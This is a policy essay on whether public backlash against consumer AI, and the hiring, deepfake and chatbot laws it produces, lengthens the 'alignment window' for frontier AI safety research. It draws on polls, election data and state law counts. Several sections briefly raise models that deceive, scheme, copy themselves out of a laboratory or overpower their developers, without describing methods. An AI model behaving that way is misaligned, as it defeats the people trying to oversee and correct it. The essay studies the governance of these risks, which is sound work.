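# Public backlash against consumer AI products and its effect on frontier AI development

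## The argument and the terms it needs

Public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is people's opposition to AI products and the companies that make them. People express it in opinion polls, lawsuits, protests and votes. Lawmakers and courts, especially in the United States, have produced many rules on hiring software, chatbots, copyright and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), but few on how companies train their most capable models or use them internally.

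Some people conclude from this contrast that public anger does nothing to reduce the risk that AI will become dangerous before researchers have learned to control it. They think the backlash would not lengthen the period in which AI can help with safety research. The argument sounds plausible but is rather hard to check, because it depends on claims about law, politics and the economics of AI companies, and a mistake about any of them could invalidate it.

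### From chips to people

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Statutes often define it by the computing power used to train it. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The easiest way to see where the law can apply to them is to follow one imaginary model from beginning to end.

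Developing a frontier model starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of the specialized processors that training needs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced ones, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The developer buys or rents many thousands of them. Chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them make up *compute*. The developer also gathers data, some scraped from the web and some bought from firms that pay people to write and label examples. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further rounds of training shape how it reasons and behaves.

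Running a finished model to answer requests is called *inference*, and it takes far less hardware than training. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The paper concludes that effective restraints most likely have to apply to training, because once a dangerous model exists, nobody can easily verify that every copy is gone.

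A developer's own staff use a model before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Internal use means the same here, and it includes models that the company never releases. The internal version can differ considerably from the one sold to customers. Staff may run a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and they may give it permissions that no customer gets, such as the power to launch training runs. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, the safety organization Apollo Research expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them. The report adds that competition may lead companies to release less of what they have, so some models could be used only internally.

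Much of the work that models do inside AI companies is AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure and oversight of the training run) and research. *Research automation* is the use of AI systems for either kind of work, including work on their own successors. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Internal use therefore comes before the public product and also helps produce it, because what a company does with this year's model affects how soon next year's arrives.

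The developer then releases the model. The developer may offer its own chatbot and sell access to other firms, which build the model into products such as a hiring tool or a companion app. App stores and social networks carry the apps and their output. The people affected at the end of this chain include job applicants whom the software screened out and people whose faces appear in fake videos. They have encountered AI through these harms but have had no contact with the training of the model.

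A government can intervene anywhere along this chain. Curl and Rozenshtein divide it into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and one company can occupy several of them. Google, for example, rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs the Gemini app. The table uses their stages but splits the developer's stage into training and internal use, because the argument depends on what happens there.

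| Point on the chain | Whom a rule binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers | US export controls on advanced chips |
| Data centers | Cloud providers | Proposed duty to identify foreign customers who rent large amounts of compute |
| Data | Companies that collect it | Illinois's requirement of consent before a company collects biometric data |
| Training | Frontier developers | Proposed government license for the largest training runs |
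| Internal use | Frontier developers | Quarterly summaries on internal use under SB 53, California's frontier AI law |
| Applications | Companies that offer or use a product | Illinois's law on discriminatory AI in hiring |
| Platforms | Websites and app stores | Federal duty to take down intimate deepfakes on notice |
| End use | Individuals | State bans on intimate deepfakes |

The last three rows list *product rules*, which apply when someone sells an AI system, offers it to the public or uses it on people. The rows on training and internal use list *frontier rules*, which apply to a developer because it trains or holds a frontier model, regardless of the product. Rules on chips, data centers and data don't fit neatly into either group. They can affect a frontier model without mentioning one.

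### Uses, models and companies

Lawyers also sort AI rules by what triggers them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes regulation of uses, models and companies (which it calls "entities").

Use-based regulation applies to how people use AI. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect a person's access to work, loans, health care and similar goods. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered a small business that posted a job ad on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Britain adopted the use-based approach as a principle. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a 2022 government paper: "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology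 itself". This approach leaves a gap for frontier risks. If a model becomes prone to deceiving people, that probably happens during training, and a business that later buys access to the model can do little to detect it.

Model-based regulation starts from a property of the model, usually training compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against mass-casualty events and other critical harms. But training compute is only a proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Research automation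 complicates this further, because a covered model could discover a more efficient design that its developer then uses to train a successor with less compute than the threshold. A legislature would have to decide in advance whether to cover the successor.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor company-based regulation, which sets rules for developers rather than for individual models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. This approach can also cover duties unrelated to a model's properties, such as guarding trade secrets, vetting staff or monitoring internal use. They concede that a spending threshold would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop.

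Which developers a law covers is a separate question from when their duties begin. Kwon and Casper find that rules for frontier AI have inherited product regulation's assumption that obligations begin when something enters the market. The clearest case is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. It directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, but enforcement applies only once a company releases the system externally. A developer could keep using the same system internally, whatever its capabilities. A law with "frontier" in its title may therefore not cover internal use.

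### The alignment window

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The *alignment window* is the period in which AI is capable enough to help substantially with safety research but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. The idea comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025).

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, safe access to better AI speeds up safety work such as alignment research, testing and cybersecurity. If AI labor speeds up capability research but not safety research, developers are likely to end up with systems they cannot control. There may be what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot" between useless and uncontrollable AI. Systems in this range could radically improve safety work, if people can draw that ability out of them, but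 would have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions in place.

The zone matters to anyone who can slow AI development only by a limited amount, because a delay inside it gives AI systems time to do safety research. Earlier systems can do little or none of this research, and later ones could already overpower their developers. Carlsmith qualifies the argument, since early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments and companies practice. The zone may also not exist, if dangerous abilities arrive together with useful ones, or developers may pass through it too quickly to use it. Better precautions raise the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, so the zone can widen even if nobody slows down.

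To measure it, pick a starting capability and an ending capability, and let $t_s$ and $t_e$ be the dates on which AI reaches them. The length of the window is $L = t_e - t_s$, and anything that shifts the two dates changes the length by

$$\Delta L = \Delta t_e - \Delta t_s.$$

A lawsuit that delays both capabilities by three months makes the window open later but leaves its length the same. This way of counting agrees with *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level.

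*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models the period between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and the second is an AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group estimates that developers going at full speed would get from the first to the second in a year and a half. This period roughly matches the alignment window, though AI might become catastrophic well before it outdoes every expert.

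A delay before the window opens can even shorten it. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives a year late while developers keep adding chips at the usual rate, which quadruples compute in a year in Gan's scenario. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's example, the same equations give a window of about 11 months instead of 18, because the developer enters it with four times the hardware. If compute had also stopped growing for that year, the window would still last 18 months. It therefore matters whether a backlash delays chips and data centers or only the products that run on them.

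Months are also not the same thing as safety research. In Gan's model a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, with only 5 percent going to safety at full speed. Safety knowledge is a stock $S$ that grows, in the simplest version, at the rate

$$\dot{S} = a\,y(s),$$

where $s$ is the share of compute in safety research, $y$ rises with that share, and $a$ is the productivity of the research. Nobody has measured $a$. At the value that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a developer that put all its compute into safety would halve the danger of any given model every 2.9 months. If the same developer paused capability research for 2.9 months and gave all its chips to customers, it would gain the months and no protection whatever, while the models already in use went on posing some risk. The reverse can happen too. Public pressure that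 moved compute into safety research would be worth something even if $L$ stayed the same.

### Five premises and a conclusion

A commentator on AI policy, Anton Leicht, came close to the argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht warned that a good deal of policy can satisfy the public's wish for AI regulation without making AI much safer, and that a retreat of advanced models into internal use could pass for a victory. The essay's target was the plan to build a popular movement, however, and it does not discuss the length of any window. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

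1. People's anger about AI attaches to harms that they meet in their own lives.
2. Law follows the anger, so lawmakers regulate those harms.
3. The resulting rules do not bind the training or internal use of frontier models.
4. Neither the rules nor the anger slows frontier work indirectly, by taking away money, staff or compute.
5. The rules do not lead to frontier rules later.

Therefore the backlash does not lengthen the alignment window.

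Premise 1 is a claim about what motivates people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents the usual picture, in which the backlash centers on tangible harms such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. Overturning that picture would require evidence that fear of losing control over AI, or anger at the race to build stronger models, brings people to meetings and changes votes. Polls in which most people agree that AI is dangerous would not be enough, because the test is salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them.

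If public anger leads to laws (premise 2), those laws should address what people complain about. American states passed almost 150 laws in 2025, but that total cannot test the premise until the laws are sorted by subject. Legislatures that ignored loud complaints, or regulated things few people had complained about, would count against the premise. So would a frontier law that a handful of experts and legislators got passed on their own. Such a law might well lengthen the window, but that would not be an effect of the backlash.

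Premise 3 can mostly be checked by reading statutes and court orders. A single counterexample would disprove its strict form, such as a product rule that requires a developer to delete a trained model or restricts what its own staff do with one. The result can depend on one verb, since a court could take "deploy" to cover a company's use of its own system, as Stix and colleagues point out. But a rule can bind training and take the developer only an afternoon to comply with, so only counterexamples that delay a capability matter for the window.

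Indirect effects are harder to determine, and they can either slow development or speed it up. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that rules on the users of AI raise the cost of adopting it, which can burden the development of models as well. A forum essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, goes much further and predicts that outrage will cut off the talent, funding and hardware needed for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. But a developer that withdraws an unpopular product can use the chips that were serving it for research. Refuting premise 4 would require a credible estimate that lost revenue, departing staff or blocked data centers had delayed the ending capability by more than the starting one.

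The remaining question is political. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, another forum essay, holds that everyday grievances may make it easier to act on larger dangers. State attorneys general can easily gain political support by investigating AI companies, and whistleblowers speak up more readily when they expect to be well received. Leicht expects the opposite, arguing that popular movements drift toward whatever cause is most popular and cannot keep rewriting their demands as the technology changes, as useful safety policy would require. Refuting premise 5 would require tracing an actual frontier rule back to a coalition, agency or statute that the product rules had created, and giving reasons to think that the rule would otherwise have failed or come later. The rule would also have to be strong enough to matter, since a developer can comply with some frontier rules, such as a duty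 to publish a safety plan, without slowing down at all.

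## What people object to, and which laws follow

Premise 1 is that people's anger about AI is linked to harms in their own lives, and premise 2 is that new laws are linked to that anger. People who tell pollsters that AI threatens human survival may still vote based on grocery prices, so election results matter as well as polls. Several organizations count state AI laws, but their totals for 2025 range from about 20 to 159.

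### What Americans tell pollsters

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, whichever pollster asks them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys of randomly chosen respondents. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 percent agreed when Pew Research Center asked a randomly chosen panel the same question.

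In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52 percent said that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked the question in slightly different words. The size of the gap depends on the wording, but negative answers still outnumber positive ones. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 percent chose. In March, Quinnipiac University asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 55 percent chose harm and 34 percent chose good. Strong opinions are mostly negative. In an Ipsos poll, 17 percent said AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent said it was "extremely good".

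Survey questions about daily life mostly measure what people think of products. Questions about speed and control are more useful for the argument about frontier models. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling group at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

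Few of these people want a permanent halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

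These are answers about developers and what they build, so they don't fit premise 1 very well. Neither does the ranking of government priorities in the AP-NORC survey. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. But "human control" is vague. Respondents may have been thinking of stopping an AI system from copying itself out of a laboratory, or of having a doctor review a diagnosis.

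The result about human survival gets the most attention. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems fair, but even a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" happen. The interviews also came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. Those warnings apparently did not change how people saw AI in their own lives, since 53 percent expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 55 percent in March.

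Fear of extinction has also grown among liberals but not conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov recruits volunteers, so its trend is more reliable than its levels. In a second poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. If the fear came only from news about the technology, conservatives should have become more afraid too. Some of the growth is probably partisan and might fade or reverse under a different president.

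When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. "Harm to humanity" includes an engineered plague, the kind of misuse that the frontier laws of California and New York address. The 52 percent may therefore have had more in mind than scams and fake videos, so the result doesn't clearly support premise 1.

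### What people vote on

All of these respondents were answering questions that someone else had chosen. The elections of November 3, 2026 are a harder test of how much people care about AI, because voters had many other concerns. Pollsters tried to measure how much AI had mattered, and their results ranged from 1 percent to 57 percent.

The lowest number comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar that AI ranked last among the options for what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, collects most of the other numbers, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds an October NBC News poll. Most of the poll questions were about data centers, often with AI in the same phrase.

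| Pollster | What voters said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% | Mills |
| TrueDot.ai | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% | Lundry |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% | Reason |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" to their vote | About 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot.ai, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 33% | Lundry |
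| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Lundry |
| TrueDot.ai, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% | Lundry |

NBC's October poll asked respondents for the single most important issue, and a plurality chose the cost of living. Its exit poll let voters call any number of issues a crucial or major factor, and most voters chose several: 90 percent chose government corruption, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. The 56 percent figure is lower than all four.

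TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters between two versions of its question. Half were asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57 percent said a lot or some. The other half first had to say whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an obvious interest in low numbers. That is a reason to distrust the choice of questions, but less reason to distrust the 24-point gap, because voters were assigned to the two versions at random.

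Reason draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. It argues that three percent is far more than data centers would have got in 2024, and that some of the people who named the cost of living were angry about data centers because they expected them to raise the price of electricity. Both points seem right. But the article acknowledges a fact that counts against its conclusion, which is that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so nobody could gain much by opposing them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and voted Republican anyway, which is compatible with that explanation.

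So a low number may partly reflect a lack of choice. In the AP-NORC survey that Labow describes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. People who trust neither party on an issue can't easily vote on it, however much they care. Mills reports a sign of this in the same Cygnal research, where voters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. They would welcome tougher treatment of the industry, though they hadn't based their vote on it.

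People object to data centers mostly because of their local effects. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40 percent opposed data centers in the country as a whole, 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Lundry, who tracked the local ballot measures, interprets the whole election as one in which voters could vote down a building but not grocery prices. The pattern is close to what premise 1 predicts.

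The people who talked to voters describe something less specific. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the webinar that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI did. Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought that wider anxieties about AI had shaped how people saw the data centers. All this comes from Mills and reflects the impressions of a few professionals rather than a measurement. If they are right, premise 1 describes the target of the anger more accurately than its source, and a politician might be able to redirect it.

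Nobody has found a large group of voters who raise the training of frontier models unprompted. Most people agree that the danger worries them when a pollster names it, but it is rarely a motive for voting. Premise 1 holds in that form.

### How many laws, and about what

Counts of the AI laws American states passed in 2025 differ. The tracking service MultiState, in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, counted 144 out of 1,208 bills, up from 99 out of 634 the year before. Of the 144, 67 deal with deepfakes, 28 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI, 22 bind only public bodies, and 27 contain no mandates and do things like set up a study group. Two of the laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are about frontier safety. They make up 1.4 percent of the total, or 7 percent of the 28 that put duties on private companies.

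The Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU) counted 159 laws for the same year, its director reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The center lists 37 data center laws separately, so those don't explain why its count is higher than MultiState's. The most likely reason is that the two organizations disagree about borderline cases, such as a privacy statute with one clause on automated decisions.

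The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, counts AI bills much more strictly. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills, of which 20 had passed. Governors had signed 11 of those, and nine were still waiting for a decision that October. The report included only bills likely to affect how private companies develop or use AI. It excluded changes to the criminal code, which removes many deepfake laws, and bills on elections, housing and workforce training. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 private-sector bills in 2025.

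Counts also differ within a single subject. NYU's center counts two laws on companion chatbots in 2025, in California and New York. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists chatbot laws from five states that year, because it includes other kinds of chatbots. The broad counts are the better guide for premise 2, because someone angry about a fake nude image wants the person who made it prosecuted, and a law allowing that would not appear on a list written for corporate lawyers.

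Brennen counts 109 AI laws for 2026 as of July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Companion chatbots became the most common topic in the legislatures, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and precautions about self-harm and about sexual content involving minors. At least six laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Several others limit algorithmic pricing or regulate AI in licensed professions.

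On frontier safety, Connecticut passed only protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Illinois went further. Its bill adds a yearly independent audit to what California and New York require. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, making Illinois the third state with a full frontier safety law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

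NYU's center publishes its full-year summary in December. It counted 38 more AI laws in the second half of 2025, many of them from California, which had not yet passed any in 2026 when Brennen wrote. If the second half of 2026 were similar, the year's total would be just under 150, slightly below 2025's, and frontier laws would still be a very small part of it.

Neither the small share nor the large total shows how strong regulation is, because a tally of enacted bills counts every law equally. One state's law against deepfakes counts the same as SB 53, which applies to the companies that train most of the world's leading models. Texas's widely discussed 2025 AI law also counts as one, although legislators removed most of its duties for private companies before passing it. The bill that Colorado's legislature passed in 2026 counts as an additional AI law, even though it cut back the state's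 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination.

Much of a chatbot law's reach depends on its definitions, so two states can pass laws with the same title that apply to quite different companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* points out that many chatbot bills exempt customer-service systems, research assistants and workplace tools, while a single chatbot may do all of those jobs and also keep a lonely person company. A developer's obligations can only be determined from the text of each law.

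### Why these laws and not others

Lawmakers regulate some of the things people complain about, but it is unclear whether they choose those subjects because of the complaints or because of other factors, such as the powers states already have, company lobbying or the federal government's attitude.

A law is easier to pass when a sympathetic victim can speak for it. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video knows what happened and can testify about it, and so can the parents of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. A rejected job applicant usually never learns whether software made the decision, and the victims of a future catastrophe can't testify at all. This fits the large number of deepfake and chatbot laws and what Brennen calls a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. It doesn't explain the new limits on algorithmic pricing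 in Connecticut and Nebraska, where each customer loses a little money and no individual victim becomes well known.

Those laws make more sense as an exercise of ordinary state powers. States have always prosecuted crimes, licensed therapists, supervised insurers and policed unfair sales practices. A legislator who extends one of these powers to AI already has an agency to enforce the rule and courts that understand it. Illinois, for example, extended its licensing rules for therapists to keep them from handing over their work to AI. Gluck and colleagues found direct evidence of this pattern: no state passed a new stand-alone law on high-risk automated decisions in 2025, and the new rules on that subject came from changes to existing laws or from agency rulemaking.

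Frontier safety has no such established place in state government. A legislature has to define a frontier model, decide what a developer should report and find somebody able to read the reports. Three states have done this, so the lack of an established practice doesn't always prevent frontier laws, but it may discourage legislators from trying to pass them. Only about 3 percent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked were about frontier and foundation models, so frontier laws are scarce partly because few are proposed.

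#### What companies changed

Lobbying is easiest to see in the chatbot bills. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon's legislature had just passed. The bills followed Oregon's structure but differed from it in similar ways:

- Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could release Meta and Google from some of the duties.
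- They limited how victims could take a company to court, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's version applied only to account holders who were minors, so a child using a free chatbot without an account would not count.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. It is unclear whether Google wrote any of the bills, and the company did not answer questions about its role. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The trade group also criticizes the provisions on child users, but for the opposite reason from safety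 advocates. It argues that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about what users do. That would be a real drawback, but the argument also suits companies that would prefer not to know whether their users are children.

Opponents of the companies also write model bills. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the privacy group EPIC, covers adults as well as children and restricts the use of personal data to make a chatbot more like a companion. More than 70 organizations support the bill, which would treat chatbots as products with standards for liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Public concern had already led legislators to take up chatbots, so the two camps were fighting over how strict the laws should be. Lobbying seems to have affected the strictness of these laws much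 more than their topic.

Industry opposition may also have led legislators elsewhere to choose narrower topics after seeing broad bills struggle. Gluck and colleagues report that broad frameworks like Colorado's met strong opposition from industry and free-market groups, while narrow bills gained support in both parties. Connecticut's Senate reduced a bill on high-risk systems mainly to disclosure rules, and even that version failed to become law.

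#### What Washington left open

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so this one relied on threats. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also directed the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and it threatened the broadband funding of states that kept them. But it named some subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, including child safety and data center infrastructure. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers.

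If the order shaped what states did, they should have turned more to the subjects it exempted and less to the others. Brennen thinks something like this may have happened, but acknowledges that chatbots and data centers would have drawn attention anyway. Combining that count with the survey by Gluck and colleagues gives a rough comparison.

| Subject | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Spared by the order? |
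|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 2 laws in the whole year | 14 laws | Yes, where they protect children |
| Data centers | 27 laws by July 1 | 28 laws | Yes |
| Frontier safety | 2 laws in the whole year | Whistleblower protections in Connecticut; Illinois bill awaiting signature | No |
| Broad rules on high-risk decisions | No new stand-alone law | Colorado cut back its 2024 law | No |

The rows for chatbots and discrimination are weaker evidence than they look, because both patterns began before Trump's order. California's chatbot bill was advancing in June 2025 (Axios, *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms*, 2025), half a year before the order. Congress was then considering a ban on all state AI laws, which the bill's sponsor called "irresponsible". Broad rules on automated decisions were also failing before the order. The number of data center laws barely changed, but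 their content did, as states that had offered tax breaks for 15 years began to impose restrictions.

The exemption does seem to have led more Republican states to regulate companion chatbots. Neither of the two states with companion-chatbot laws in 2025 was under Republican control, but eight of the 14 in 2026 were. The exemption let Republican legislators vote for a child-safety bill without defying the president. This isn't proof, because parents in Republican states had the same reasons to be alarmed in 2026 as everyone else, and Republican Utah had regulated mental-health chatbots a year earlier.

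The order may also have kept some states from passing any AI laws. Twenty-nine had passed them by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. Brennen looked for evidence that the threat to broadband money was responsible. States without a new AI law had more broadband money to lose, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million, but California accounted for almost all of the difference. Once California passed a law, as expected, the states without one would have less to lose on average. Party control also made little difference. Sixty-one percent of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

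By June 2026 the administration had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, according to ABC News. The Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, even though the order did not exempt its subject. The bill's sponsor dismissed the threat. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that combined rules on catastrophic risk with provisions for protecting children, such as a published protection plan. Some sponsors may have been trying to fit the order's exemption, or simply to win votes.

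Congress influenced state laws mostly by not passing its own. Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids* describes several federal bills on children and chatbots, one of which was awaiting an unscheduled vote of the full Senate. Federal bills on frontier models had not become law either. Because this inaction left both subjects open to the states, it can't explain why they chose chatbots over frontier models.

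#### Anger without a law

The best test of premise 2 is a harm that people are angry about but lawmakers have left alone, and job loss is the obvious candidate. It affects people's lives directly, and about 8 in 10 Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers, a goal Republicans and Democrats share. Yet the state laws that Brennen describes for 2026 include nothing on layoffs. The closest they come is rules on licensed professions. In the webinar that Mills reports, Mamo admitted that policymakers don't have a robust answer. They could regulate layoffs caused by AI, but someone would have to establish that AI was the cause.

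Job loss and safety standards both count against the simple premise that public anger leads to law. Safety standards have 86 percent support but full laws in only three states. The gap between opinion and policy also exists outside the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, who would regulate, and at what level. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference was equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Among the major powers, American policy matched respondents' preferences least, including those of American respondents.

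People can prefer safety without being angry about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though there is a good deal of worry in the West. Lundgren and Tallberg also found a weaker preference for safety among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs. Lawmakers tend to be such people and to know others like them, which might explain a little of the gap.

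Premise 2 needs rewording. Public anger gets a subject onto the agenda, but a law follows most readily when a state already has a suitable power, companies can accept the text and the federal government doesn't object strongly. Chatbots met all these conditions in 2026, but frontier training met few of them, so its absence from most states' laws is poor evidence that voters would oppose regulating it or fail to notice. The obstacles are largely institutional, and three states have already overcome them.

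## What hiring, deepfake and chatbot rules require of a developer

Premise 3 is that the rules that come out of public anger do not bind the training or internal use of frontier models. This claim is about the rules' wording, so it can be checked by reading them. The test case here is a hypothetical "internal-only developer", a company that trains a frontier model, lets its own staff use it and offers it to nobody else. If a law on hiring, deepfakes or chatbots requires anything of this company, the strict form of the premise is false, and it then matters how long compliance takes.

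| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | Main duty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Using software to screen candidates for a job or promotion | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice to candidates | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and users of decision software | The software materially influences a decision about a job, loan, home or similar good | Documentation, notices, human review on request | $20,000 per violation |
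| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Employers | Relying on software to discipline or fire someone | Human corroboration and a written notice | $500 per violation |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | People who publish intimate images without consent; platforms | Publication; a victim's request | Not to publish; removal within 48 hours | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child |
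| California AB 621 (from January 2026) | People who make, share or knowingly help to distribute sexual deepfakes | Lack of consent | To stop, or to stop helping | $250,000 in damages |
| New York's companion law (from November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Offering one to a New Yorker | Self-harm protocol, reminders that it is not human | $15,000 a day |
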